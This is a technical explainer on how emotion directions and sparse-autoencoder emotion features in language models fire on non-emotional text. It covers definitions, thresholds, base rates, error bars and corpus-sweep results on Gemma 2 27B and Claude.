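# Off-target activation of language-model emotion directions on non-emotional text

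## What emotion directions and features are, and when an activation counts as off-target

Off-target activation occurs when an emotion detector inside a language model responds to text that does not contain the emotion. Researchers use two kinds of detector. An emotion direction (also called an emotion vector or emotion probe) is a vector that researchers compute by comparing the model's internal activity on texts about one emotion with its activity on other texts. An emotion feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the model's activity into simpler parts. Researchers name the feature after an emotion when the text that activates it suggests that emotion. Either kind of detector might respond to a manual that explains a "kernel panic" (an operating system crash). Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the researcher says the detector detects.

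A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer of the model in turn adds to those numbers. The values in the list at one token and one layer form a vector called the activation. Papers also use "activation" to mean how high a direction or feature scores. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each list. In models of this kind, the activation at a token can depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones.

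### The recipe for a direction

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B and reprinted the original word list, topics and prompts.

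1. Take 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbor who starts a renovation or a tenant who receives an eviction notice.
2. Have Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories for every pairing of word and topic, 205,200 stories in all. The prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the fear has to come through in what the character does, says and notices.
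3. Run the stories through the model under study, record the residual stream, and average it over the tokens of each story from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. Average again over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, and subtract the mean over all the emotions.
5. Run a set of emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, find the main axes along which their activations vary (the principal components), keep enough of these to explain 50% of the variance, and remove them from every emotion's vector.

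In symbols, let $h_{s,t}$ be the activation at token $t$ of story $s$ at one chosen layer, $T_s$ the number of tokens in the story, and $S_e$ the set of stories for emotion $e$. Steps 3 and 4 give

$$\mu_e=\frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s\in S_e}\frac{1}{T_s-49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s}h_{s,t},\qquad v_e=\mu_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k .$$

If the columns of $U$ are the neutral components, step 5 gives $\tilde v_e=(I-UU^\top)v_e$. The score of a new token with activation $h_t$ is its projection onto the result:

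$$z_e(t)=\frac{h_t\cdot\tilde v_e}{\lVert\tilde v_e\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the vector's length puts all 171 scores in the same units. Sofroniew and colleagues sometimes also divide by the length of $h_t$, which gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. Their main results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so Hollowell used layer 31 of 46 in Gemma.

Every story in step 4 is emotional, so the direction for "afraid" points from emotion in general toward fear. The recipe uses neutral text only in step 5, to remove components, and never compares frightened text with neutral text such as a tax form. It therefore doesn't determine how a tax form will score.

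Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever topic and genre contribute equally to every emotion, since all 171 emotions share the same topics and all the stories are short fiction by the same model. It doesn't remove anything that varies with the emotion. If frightened characters spend more time in dark stairwells than proud ones do, the direction for "afraid" will partly represent stairwells. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that some confounds from the stories remain even after step 5, which smoothed out token-to-token fluctuations but didn't change their qualitative findings. The story labels seem accurate. Hollowell read 300 of the regenerated stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, though no second reader checked this judgment.

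Other groups use variations of this method. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) studies eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, using texts from GoEmotions (a public set of Reddit comments with emotion labels) and averaging over all the tokens of each comment. It also subtracts the mean of the other seven emotions instead of the mean of all eight, which gives the same direction. With $E$ emotions, the difference from the mean of the others is $E/(E-1)$ times the difference from the overall mean, so the vector is only longer, here by a factor of 8/7, and dividing by its length removes that factor. The choice of texts and of emotions to compare does change the direction. For example, comparing "fear" with seven other emotions is a different contrast from comparing "afraid" with a list that also includes "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", although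 the two directions have nearly the same name.

### Why a feature has a zero and a direction has none

A sparse autoencoder starts without any list of emotions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a very large number of feature values, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the total amount of feature activity, so that a few features have to do the work at any one token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. The value of feature $i$ is

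$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

where training sets the vector $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. (They then multiply by the length of the feature's decoder vector, which changes the scale and leaves the zeros where they are.) The feature is exactly zero unless $w_i\cdot x$ exceeds $-b_i$, and that seldom happens: on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which in the largest autoencoder is fewer than one in 100,000.

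"The feature is active" therefore has a plain meaning, and a tester can count how often it is true on neutral text without first choosing a cutoff. But training sets the built-in cutoff to serve reconstruction and sparsity, without any definition of where fear stops, so a small positive value may mean very little.

A direction gives some score at every token, because the dot product of two long vectors is practically never exactly zero. The sign of the score is not much help either. Write the activation as $m+d_t$, where $m$ is the average activation over ordinary text and $d_t$ is whatever is particular to this token, and let $u_e$ be the emotion's vector scaled to length one. Then

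$$z_e(t)=m\cdot u_e+d_t\cdot u_e .$$

The first term is an offset that is the same at every token but differs between emotions. Step 4 of the recipe subtracts a mean from the vectors but not from the activations later projected onto them, so the offset need not be zero. Hollowell encountered this offset on Gemma with twelve short prompts, each evoking one emotion. The intended emotion never had the highest raw score, but after Hollowell subtracted each direction's own average, it ranked in the top fifteen for all twelve prompts. The second test is easier, and Hollowell introduced the correction only after the strict test had failed, so the result is only suggestive. But the offsets were large, so a positive score on the fear direction does not by itself show that fear is present.

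A direction is also named in advance, from the label on the stories, whereas a feature is named afterwards from the text that activated it, so its name is a guess about what it means. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) looked for emotion features by running eight emotional texts and eight neutral ones (on scheduling, cooking, weather and similar topics) through a model and keeping the features that went above 5 on the emotional texts and stayed below 1 on the neutral ones. This left 310 features at layer 22. Glover notes that a passage about grief also activates features for memory and for physical heaviness. If a heaviness feature is labelled as grief, its response to a sentence about moving a piano will seem off-target even though the feature is working correctly. Eight neutral texts also leave most kinds of neutral text untested.

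### Five grades of emotional content

Templeton and colleagues require that when a feature is active, "the relevant concept is reliably present in the context". They call this specificity, though statisticians call it precision and use "specificity" for something else. The meaning of "present" is fairly clear for one of their examples, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for fear. A text can express fear, attribute it to somebody, describe a situation that would evoke it, merely mention the word, or do none of these. For one sentence of each kind, the table shows whether a high score on a fear direction would be on-target under four claims about what the direction detects.

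| Grade | Sentence | "The writer is voicing fear" | "The text says that someone is afraid" | "The broad concept of fear is in play" | "A word for fear appears" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | "I'm scared, please don't hang up." | on | on | on | on |
| Attributed | "Maria feared that the rope would not hold." | off | on | on | on |
| Evoking | "She lived alone, and someone was trying the handle of her bedroom door." | off | off | on | off |
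| Mentioned | "In the index, 'fear' comes between 'fasting' and 'feast'." | off | off | off | on |
| None | "The bracket takes two 8 mm bolts." | off | off | off | off |

Only the bottom row is off-target under every claim. Activations on sentences about brackets are therefore indisputably false positives, but the false positive rate on such sentences is also the easiest to keep low.

The grades follow distinctions that emotion annotators already make. *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (2024) uses the linguist Raphaël Micheli's division of emotion into labeled emotion ("I am happy today"), displayed emotion, which shows in interjections and punctuation, and suggested emotion, where the writer only describes a situation ("She gave me a gift"). Labeled and displayed emotion can both occur in text that expresses an emotion, and suggested emotion is the evoking grade. Attribution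 needs its own grade because a text may describe several people in different emotional states. In *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022), a model that assigned emotions to each person separately strongly outperformed models that worked on the text as a whole. The reader's emotional state can also differ from those in the text, so *EmoBank* (2022) gave annotators separate instructions for the emotion a text expresses and the emotion it would evoke in an average reader. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) separates what the author felt, what the author expressed, what readers think the author felt, and what readers feel themselves.

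The evoking grade causes the most trouble in practice. In *Emotion Identification for French in Written Texts* (2024), both the trained model and the human annotators found suggested emotion hard to recognize. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains matched pairs of stories that show why. In one story, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In its neutral twin, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother has co-signed the account. Neither story contains a word for anger. An off-the-shelf emotion classifier could distinguish the emotional stories from their neutral twins as a group, but it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of them, against 82.5% for a comparison set that does contain emotion words. A filter that looks for emotion words would let all of these stories into a "neutral" corpus, and a direction's response to the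 empty college fund would be wrongly counted as a false positive.

### Which grades count for whom

Sofroniew and colleagues make the third claim in the table. They interpret their directions as encoding the broad concept of an emotion, and they say a direction should respond to overt expressions of the emotion, references to someone known to be feeling it, and situations likely to provoke it. They do not claim that the model feels anything. So "absent" describes the text, and situations likely to provoke the emotion count as on-target. Their list does not include bare mentions, and in their tests they treat a reaction to the word alone as something that should disappear by the late layers of the model. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar scores at the emotion word, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to near zero.

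An example from Sofroniew and colleagues shows that whether an activation counts as off-target depends on what the direction is claimed to track. A user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation of the "terrified" direction rose in the late layers. If the direction is meant to detect the writer's emotion, this is a false positive, because the user is cheerful and nobody in the text is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the rise as evidence that the direction follows the meaning of the prompt, since the higher dose is dangerous.

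They also hold that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant to predicting what comes next. They found that scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model replies, correlated at 0.87 with scores over the reply itself. The colon expresses no emotion, so a tester who grades only the text up to that point may call a high score there off-target, even if the reply that follows is sympathetic.

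Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether "emotion" is the right name. The "desperate" direction rose during a coding session when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Sofroniew and colleagues can count this as on-target, because running out of budget can make people desperate. Peiris offers another reading, in which the direction represents the situation itself, an agent whose options are narrowing, and lines up with desperation only because people describe such situations in emotional language. The recipe cannot separate the two readings, because nearly all stories about desperate people are about people with few options. Peiris reinterprets published results and proposes experiments but doesn't run any. The objection still matters for choosing test material. An unemployed tenant with an eviction notice fits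 both readings, while a scheduling program with one free slot left fits only the second. If the "desperate" direction activates on the scheduling program, that activation is off-target for desperation but on-target for narrowing options.

### The definition

An activation is off-target when it scores above the chosen threshold on text where the emotion in the detector's name is absent. The tester must define "absent" in advance, because the idea of a text evoking an emotion can be interpreted loosely. If people are shown a high-scoring paragraph from a pharmacology handbook and told that the direction stands for fear, many will find something in it to be afraid of.

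Besides deciding which of the five grades count, the tester has to specify how much of the preceding text a judge reads, because earlier emotional content can affect activations on later words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model two versions of a message in which a couple's ten-year marriage had lately been "really hard" or "really good", followed by identical words about an anniversary party. In the late layers, the "happy" scores differed on the identical words. A judge who read only the party text would give both versions the same grade.

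Whether an activation counts as off-target also depends on whether the unit is the token or the passage. Among the documents that most strongly activated the 171 directions, Hollowell found 148 that contained the emotion word. The peak token (the highest-scoring one) was that word in only nine of them. A rule that counts every high score on a comma as off-target would include many scores from passages that are emotional.

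A fear direction that activates on an angry letter is off-target by the definition, since fear is absent. But the letter is emotional, so the error is a confusion between emotions, which testing on neutral text cannot reveal. On Gemma, the directions for the near-synonyms "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, so a high "afraid" score on a passage labeled "scared" should not count as an error.

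## Setting a threshold and computing error rates

A reported false positive rate of 2% for a fear direction is incomplete unless the report also states whether it counts tokens or documents, how the scores are scaled, and what threshold was used. The same activations can give very different rates under different choices, so a tester has to settle all three before measuring.

### Tokens, passages or documents

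An emotion detector scores every token, but most users want a verdict on a whole message or document, so they need a rule for combining the scores. Khan and colleagues average the activations over a text's tokens and project the average onto the direction, which gives the same number as averaging the token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers several other rules, including the highest token score, the last token's score, and the highest average over any window of consecutive tokens.

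Scoring a document by its highest token score can produce many false positives among long documents, even when the error rate per token is tiny. The natural-text corpus that Hollowell ran through Gemma has 47,274 documents and 25.1 million tokens, or about 531 tokens per document. If each neutral token had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a neutral document of that length would have a $1-0.999^{531}$, or 41%, chance of containing at least one false positive. Errors tend to cluster in the same documents, so the true figure would be lower. Averaging the token scores can instead miss emotional passages, because one frightened sentence barely changes the mean of a long report. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes that average over tokens with learned weights triggered too often on long inputs, and replaced the weighted average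 with a maximum when scoring.

Doctors have a similar problem when a scan yields several observations per patient. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012) advises choosing the unit that matches the clinical decision. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to find messages that express fear should report error rates per message and calibrate the threshold on messages similar in length to the ones they will search.

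Token position also matters. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes to track four states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight chat models. They asked each model how long its previous reply had been, a question with no emotional content, and read the probes at the start of the answer. Compared with the same position after the user's ordinary next message, the scores moved up or down by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as much as they did after a question about the model's feelings. A threshold calibrated on tokens in the middle of documents may therefore give a very different error rate at the start of a reply.

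### Raw projection, cosine or standardized score

The raw projection grows with the length of the activation vector. On Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the average length rose from about 940 at the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31, so a raw threshold works for only one layer. Dividing by the length gives a cosine, which is easier to compare across layers. The division can also change which tokens score highest, because activations at the same layer differ in length. Sofroniew and colleagues used projections for their sweep over documents and cosines for their twelve test prompts, so a threshold from one can't be used for the other. A tester who hasn't chosen between the two measures can save the lengths along with the projections and compute cosines later. Hollowell's sweep saved only the projections, so computing exact cosines would require running the model again.

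A cosine still includes the offset, the part of the score that comes from the model's average activation. In a follow-up study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) applied the same 171 directions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 on 500 neutral dialogues, at three model sizes. The two versions' average cosines correlated above 0.99 at every size. After Hollowell subtracted each model's mean activation, the correlation was 0.83 for the smallest model, −0.12 for the middle one and 0.95 for the largest. Much of the apparent agreement about neutral text had come from the offsets.

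To remove the offset, a tester can standardize each direction's score:

$$\hat z_e=\frac{z_e-a_e}{b_e},$$

where $z_e$ is the raw score, and $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of that direction's scores on a reference corpus. For one direction with its own threshold this makes no difference, since the same tokens stay above the line. It matters when somebody compares directions or applies one threshold to all of them.

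In Hollowell's test of twelve emotional prompts, the right emotion never ranked first on raw scores, but after centering it ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all twelve. A random ranking would put it there only about 9% of the time per prompt, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, although Hollowell chose the top-15 criterion after the first-place criterion had failed. Hollowell centered the scores by subtracting averages from the same twelve prompts. A tester with a single message has no such averages and must take the reference values from other text. Khan and colleagues do this in their sentiment classifiers by fitting the standardization on training texts only.

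### Why the 90th percentile is not an error rate

Sofroniew and colleagues illustrate their directions with text snippets, highlighting the tokens that score above the 90th percentile of the dataset. Hollowell does the same on Gemma, with a separate cutoff for each direction. By definition, 10% of tokens exceed a direction's 90th percentile, so a highlighted token isn't necessarily a detection. In Hollowell's corpus, about 2.5 million tokens exceed the cutoff for each direction, and as many would for a random direction.

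The cutoff fixes the share of tokens that count as high, but not how many of them are false positives. If the cutoff highlights 10% of the tokens in the corpus and only 1% belong to passages expressing fear, at least nine in ten highlighted tokens must be false positives, however good the fear direction is. If 20% belong to such passages, there need not be any false positives. The convention is harmless in the figures, which are meant to show where in a passage the score rises.

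A threshold meant to limit false positives has to be set on text the tester has judged neutral, and its error rate has to be measured on different neutral text. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models as classifiers, warns that a threshold tuned on one dataset can overfit to it and miss its target in use. In its example, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers. If the true rate is 1.5%, it sends 750, but the difference would barely show up in a test with equal numbers of good and bad emails.

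The amount of neutral text needed depends on the false positive rate the tester will accept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) works through this problem for monitors of AI agents. In the simplest version, the tester scores $m$ independent neutral texts and sets the threshold at the highest score. The true false positive rate can then exceed a limit $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ texts came from the top $\alpha$ of the score distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below 5%, the tester needs 59 texts for a limit of 5%, 299 for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The texts must be independent, so 59 tokens from one manual don't count as 59 texts. Even a very large sample doesn't guarantee that a threshold this strict will catch much of the emotion, or that the neutral texts resemble the ones the detector will be used on later.

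### From an activation to an emotion

Suppose the tester has fixed the threshold and labeled every passage in a test set as containing fear or not. Three different rates can then describe the detector:

- Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of frightened passages that score above the threshold.
- The false positive rate, $f$, is the share of passages without fear that score above it.
- Specificity, in the sense that interpretability papers use, is the share of passages above the threshold that contain fear.

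Only the last depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all passages that contain fear. Out of $N$ passages, $\pi N$ contain fear and $\pi sN$ of those score above the threshold. The other $(1-\pi)N$ contribute $(1-\pi)fN$ false positives. Hence

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Neuroscientists have long argued about this step. One study may find a pattern of brain activity in people who report anxiety, and a later study may conclude that someone else is anxious because they show the same pattern. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that this conclusion is safe only if nothing but anxiety produces the pattern. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called such reasoning "reverse inference" because it runs from the activation to the mental process, while the experiments ran from the process to the activation.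 Reading fear off a high score on a fear direction is the same kind of inference. The stories from which researchers compute a direction can show that fear raises the score, which is a fact about $s$, but not how often other things raise it.

Poldrack used the formula above to calculate how much evidence reverse inference provides. In a database of 3,222 brain-imaging comparisons, Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with language, was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%). If the prior probability that a comparison involves language is 50%, seeing the area active raises it to 69%. If the prior is 1%, it rises only to about 2%.

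The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{s}{f}.$$

The Bayes factor, $s/f$, measures how far an activation should shift the odds. For Broca's area it is 2.3, and by a common convention anything below 3 is weak evidence and anything above 10 is strong. The base rate depends on the text being tested, just as *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* says the prior for a brain scan depends on the task people were doing in the scanner. Even if $s$ and $f$ stayed the same, a fear direction would have a much higher specificity on messages to a crisis line than on tax manuals, so a specificity figure without its base rate can't be applied to other text.

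### A worked example

Hollowell's natural-text sweep is enough for a rough estimate. For each of the 171 directions, Hollowell measured how far the scores on that emotion's own stories lay above the scores on natural text, in units of the natural-text spread, σ. The median separation was 2.08σ. The smallest was 1.01σ, and "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" were all below 1.2σ. The largest was 3.86σ, for "playful", closely followed by "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy".

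If natural-text scores and story scores both follow normal curves with the same spread, and the threshold is the average story score, then half the emotional text scores above the threshold, so $s$ is 50%. $f$ is the share of the natural-text curve above the threshold, which is 1.9% when the averages are 2.08σ apart. Among 100,000 passages with a base rate of 1%, the detector would find 500 of the 1,000 emotional ones and wrongly flag about 1,860 of the other 99,000, for a specificity of 21%. The table repeats the calculation for the weakest and strongest directions and for other base rates.

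| Separation | False positive rate | Specificity at π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01σ (smallest) | 15.6% | 76% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 2.08σ (median) | 1.9% | 96% | 75% | 21% | 3% |
| 3.86σ (largest) | 0.006% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The median direction has a Bayes factor of about 27, which is strong evidence by the convention above. It looks excellent on a test set that is half emotional and half neutral, a common design, but if only 1% of passages were emotional, nearly four in five of its detections would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 3σ would make 57% of its detections correct, but the detector would then miss 82% of the emotional passages.

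These percentages are calculated from Hollowell's separations and are not measured error rates. The normal curve is the most doubtful assumption for the strongest directions, because their false positive rate depends entirely on the extreme tail. If the natural-text scores instead follow a heavier-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom), the specificity at 3.86σ and a 1% base rate falls from 99% to 71%, while the figure at 2.08σ falls only from 21% to 19%. Heavy tails are plausible, since many of the highest scores in the same study fell on digits and punctuation.

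The natural text also included chats and other everyday writing, some of it emotional. A high score on an emotional passage isn't a false positive, so counting it as one probably makes some of the weak directions look worse than they are. Hollowell suggests that "upset" and its neighbors separate poorly because generic distress is common in ordinary text.

The comparison also sets scores pooled over whole stories against scores of single tokens. Single-token scores vary more than averages, so passage averages of natural text would have a smaller spread, and the same gap would be a larger number of σ. The assumption of equal spread is doubtful for the same reason. That assumption affects the 3σ figures but not the table, where the threshold is at the middle of the story scores.

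The sensitivity estimate is probably too high, because Hollowell computed the directions from the same stories that served as the emotional text. Forum posts by frightened people may well score lower than Claude's stories about frightened characters. Hollowell therefore describes the separations as a check on scale, not as independent evidence of what the directions mean.

### Error bars when tokens come in documents

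Running a direction over 1,000 neutral documents of 500 tokens each gives half a million scores, but far fewer independent observations. If a manual on crash recovery raises the fear score on one token, it will probably do so on many others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses the same problem in language-model benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error.

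For a false positive rate, let $a_i$ be 1 if token $i$ scores above the threshold and 0 otherwise, let $\hat f$ be the average of $a_i$ over all $n$ tokens, and let $c$ run over the documents. Miller's formula then amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat f)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(a_i-\hat f)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a document before squaring them, so errors that cluster in the same document count for more. Suppose the measured rate is 2%. Treating the tokens as independent gives a 95% interval of 2% ± 0.04 percentage points. If the correlation between two tokens of the same document is 0.1, the standard error is about seven times larger and the interval becomes 2% ± 0.28 points. The half million tokens are then equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones. With a sensitivity of 50% and a base rate of 1%, both taken as known, that interval for $f$ implies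 that between 18% and 23% of the tokens above the threshold are emotional.

Resampling does the same job without a formula. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times to measure how much the statistic varies. For a neutral corpus, the clusters are documents. If the tester generated several documents from each of a few topics, it is safer to resample by topic, as Martorell and Bianchi did with their conversations.

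Both methods need a fair number of documents. The usual "plus or minus" intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that they become unreliable below a few hundred data points. The paper favors a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

If none of $m$ independent neutral texts exceeds the threshold, the false positive rate could still be high when $m$ is small. Its 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ that solves $(1-f)^m=0.05$. For eight texts, the number Glover used to screen emotion features, the limit is 31%. Even this limit doesn't hold for the features that passed the screen, because Glover selected them from a very large number of candidates for having little or no activation on those same eight texts.

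## Running a direction over ordinary documents

A corpus sweep runs the model over a large collection of ordinary documents and records a direction's score at every token. It can turn up triggers nobody thought to test, such as an engine patent or a placeholder in a chat log. It can also give an error rate, depending on which tokens people then read. Published sweeps of emotion directions have focused mostly on the highest-scoring tokens, which show what kinds of mistakes a direction can make but not how common they are.

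### The procedure

1. Collect documents that played no part in computing the direction. Hollowell used a script that rejected exact duplicates and checked for overlap with the emotion stories.
2. Run the model and save every token's score, the length of its activation, and its place in the document. For 171 directions and 25.1 million tokens, the scores would take up about 9 gigabytes at two bytes each.
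3. Set the threshold on separate neutral text.
4. Draw three samples: the highest-scoring tokens, a random sample of all the tokens above the threshold, and a random sample of the whole corpus.
5. Shuffle the samples together, remove the scores and any highlighting so that they can't sway the readers, and have the readers judge from the surrounding text whether the emotion is present, under the definition fixed in advance.

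The two random samples are enough to estimate all three rates from the previous section. Let $q$ be the share of the corpus above the threshold, $p$ the share of the high-scoring sample in which readers find the emotion, and $\pi$ the share of the whole-corpus sample in which they find it. Then $p$ is the specificity, and

$$f=\frac{q(1-p)}{1-\pi},\qquad s=\frac{qp}{\pi}.$$

Suppose that 1% of tokens exceed the threshold, and that readers find fear around 60 of 300 high-scoring tokens and 9 of 300 tokens from the whole corpus. The specificity is then 20%, the false positive rate 0.82% and the sensitivity 6.7%. Because the base rate is estimated from only nine cases, its 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The false positive rate hardly changes over that interval, because $1-\pi$ stays close to 1. A small sample of the whole corpus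 is therefore enough for a tester who only needs the false positive rate.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used a similar design for a direction that separates positive from negative sentiment. They divided the range of scores on a collection of web text into 20 equal intervals, drew 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 label each token using a short stretch of surrounding text but not the score. Humans checked the labels only cursorily. With thresholds at the top and bottom 0.1% of scores, GPT-4's labels matched the direction's classification for 78% to 89% of tokens, depending on how the researchers computed the direction. Sampling by interval provides tokens from every level of activation, but the intervals contain very different numbers of tokens, so estimating a rate for the whole corpus requires weighting each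 interval by its number of tokens.

Hollowell's sweep can't supply the random sample in step 4, because it saved complete token scores only for the documents containing each direction's highest scores, 723 documents in all, and kept summary statistics for the rest. Those 723 documents are also unrepresentative in length, averaging about 1,150 tokens against 531 for the whole corpus. Some difference is expected because each additional token gives a document another chance at an extreme score.

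### What the strongest examples can show

Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 over documents from two sets of chatbot conversations, Common Corpus, and part of a text collection called the Pile. For some directions, they showed the snippets with the strongest activation and confirmed that activation was high on text illustrating the corresponding emotion.

That is good evidence about extreme scores. If the top snippets for "afraid" had come from tax forms, the direction would have had the wrong name. But it is weak evidence about the lower scores that a detector would mostly deal with. In a corpus the size of Hollowell's, the twenty strongest tokens would be one in 125,000 of those above the 90th percentile. All twenty could come from frightening passages even if most of the others came from tax forms. Sofroniew and colleagues also don't report how many strong snippets lacked the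 emotion, so specificity is unknown even for the highest scores.

Strongly activating examples are better evidence that a probe is bad than that it is good, as a second experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues shows. They wanted a probe to track a speaker's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the speaker didn't show it. They generated dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else, and trained a logistic regression classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71% when the character expressed the emotion naturally and 76% when the character hid it. It did worst, at 39%, when the character discussed a neutral topic, but this was still far above the 6.7% expected from guessing.

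The probe did much worse on natural documents. The passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content, and the scores were very low overall. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts and would have shared those quirks, so the probe's high accuracy on them couldn't rule this out.

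With a threshold taken from the training dialogues, a probe that scores low on all natural text would produce few false positives, but it would also detect very little. A top-scoring passage without visible emotion isn't necessarily a false positive, because the researchers designed this probe to find emotions that speakers don't show. The sweep gave them good reason to distrust the probe, but it didn't measure how often the probe was wrong.

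### Where the scores peaked on Gemma

Hollowell repeated the sweep on Gemma 2 27B, using 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) from the same four sources. While choosing examples for a figure, Hollowell noticed that most of the highest-scoring passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion. The scores peaked on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't", and on citations and figure references. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both directions.

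These passages are the clearest candidates for off-target activation in either sweep. They also fit poorly with Hollowell's general conclusion that the directions reliably find emotional passages and only misplace the peak within them. That may be true of most of the 171 directions, but Hollowell didn't publish how many top passages contain the emotion, so it's unclear how unusual "desperate" and "surprised" are.

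What Hollowell did count was the kind of token on which each direction reached its highest score in the whole corpus:

| Kind of token | Directions peaking there | Share of 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 36 | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 23 | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 20 | 11.7% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 11 | 6.4% |
| Content word | 81 | 47.4% |

The first four kinds, which Hollowell calls "structurally non-conceptual", account for 90 of the 171 peaks (52.6%). They account for 48.4% of the 3,420 windows of text obtained by taking the top 20 for each direction.

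Hollowell treats the 52.6% as a minimum for how often the peak is misleading, because some of the content words may be irrelevant too. Those words are hard to judge out of context, since "pounding" could describe a heart or a hammer. As an estimate of how often a direction is wrong about a passage, however, the figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a direction may peak on a comma in a paragraph that does express fear, and too low because a direction may peak on a content word in a patent that expresses no emotion.

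Hollowell also doesn't report how common these tokens are in the corpus, which would help interpret the table. Function words and punctuation make up much of ordinary English, so a token picked at random would often be one of them. The mix of tokens in the table is more informative than the total. Numerals are almost certainly overrepresented among the peaks, and function words underrepresented.

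#### The random-direction control

Hollowell ran the same analysis on 200 random directions to test whether the pattern is specific to emotion. The random directions peaked on the four non-conceptual kinds of token 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion directions. So directions in general tend to peak on such tokens, not just emotion directions.

The 51.5% matches neither of the earlier figures for the emotion directions, and Hollowell doesn't explain why. It would be 88 of the 171 top peaks instead of 90, so a small change in how the analysis decoded or classified tokens might account for it. The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison, because the gap is 13.4 or 14.5 percentage points depending on which figure is used. An automated audit recomputed the 52.6% from the released data but couldn't check the random-direction result, which requires text that Hollowell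 isn't allowed to redistribute.

Many emotion directions share the same peak, so there are fewer independent observations than directions. The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker than the 2.5 to 3 standard errors that a gap of that size would represent if each direction contributed one independent peak.

One plausible reason for the general pattern is that a token whose activation vector has an unusually large norm can get an extreme projection on many unrelated directions. Ranking the tokens by cosine similarity, which removes the effect of the norm, would test this.

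#### Placeholders and shared peaks

The numerals come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the chat collections, which replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". The peak falls on the digit, as in Hollowell's example, "NAME_1 was overjoyed". All 36 emotions that peak this way, including "grateful", "embarrassed" and "outraged", concern how one person relates to or is seen by another, and conversations about such emotions tend to name people.

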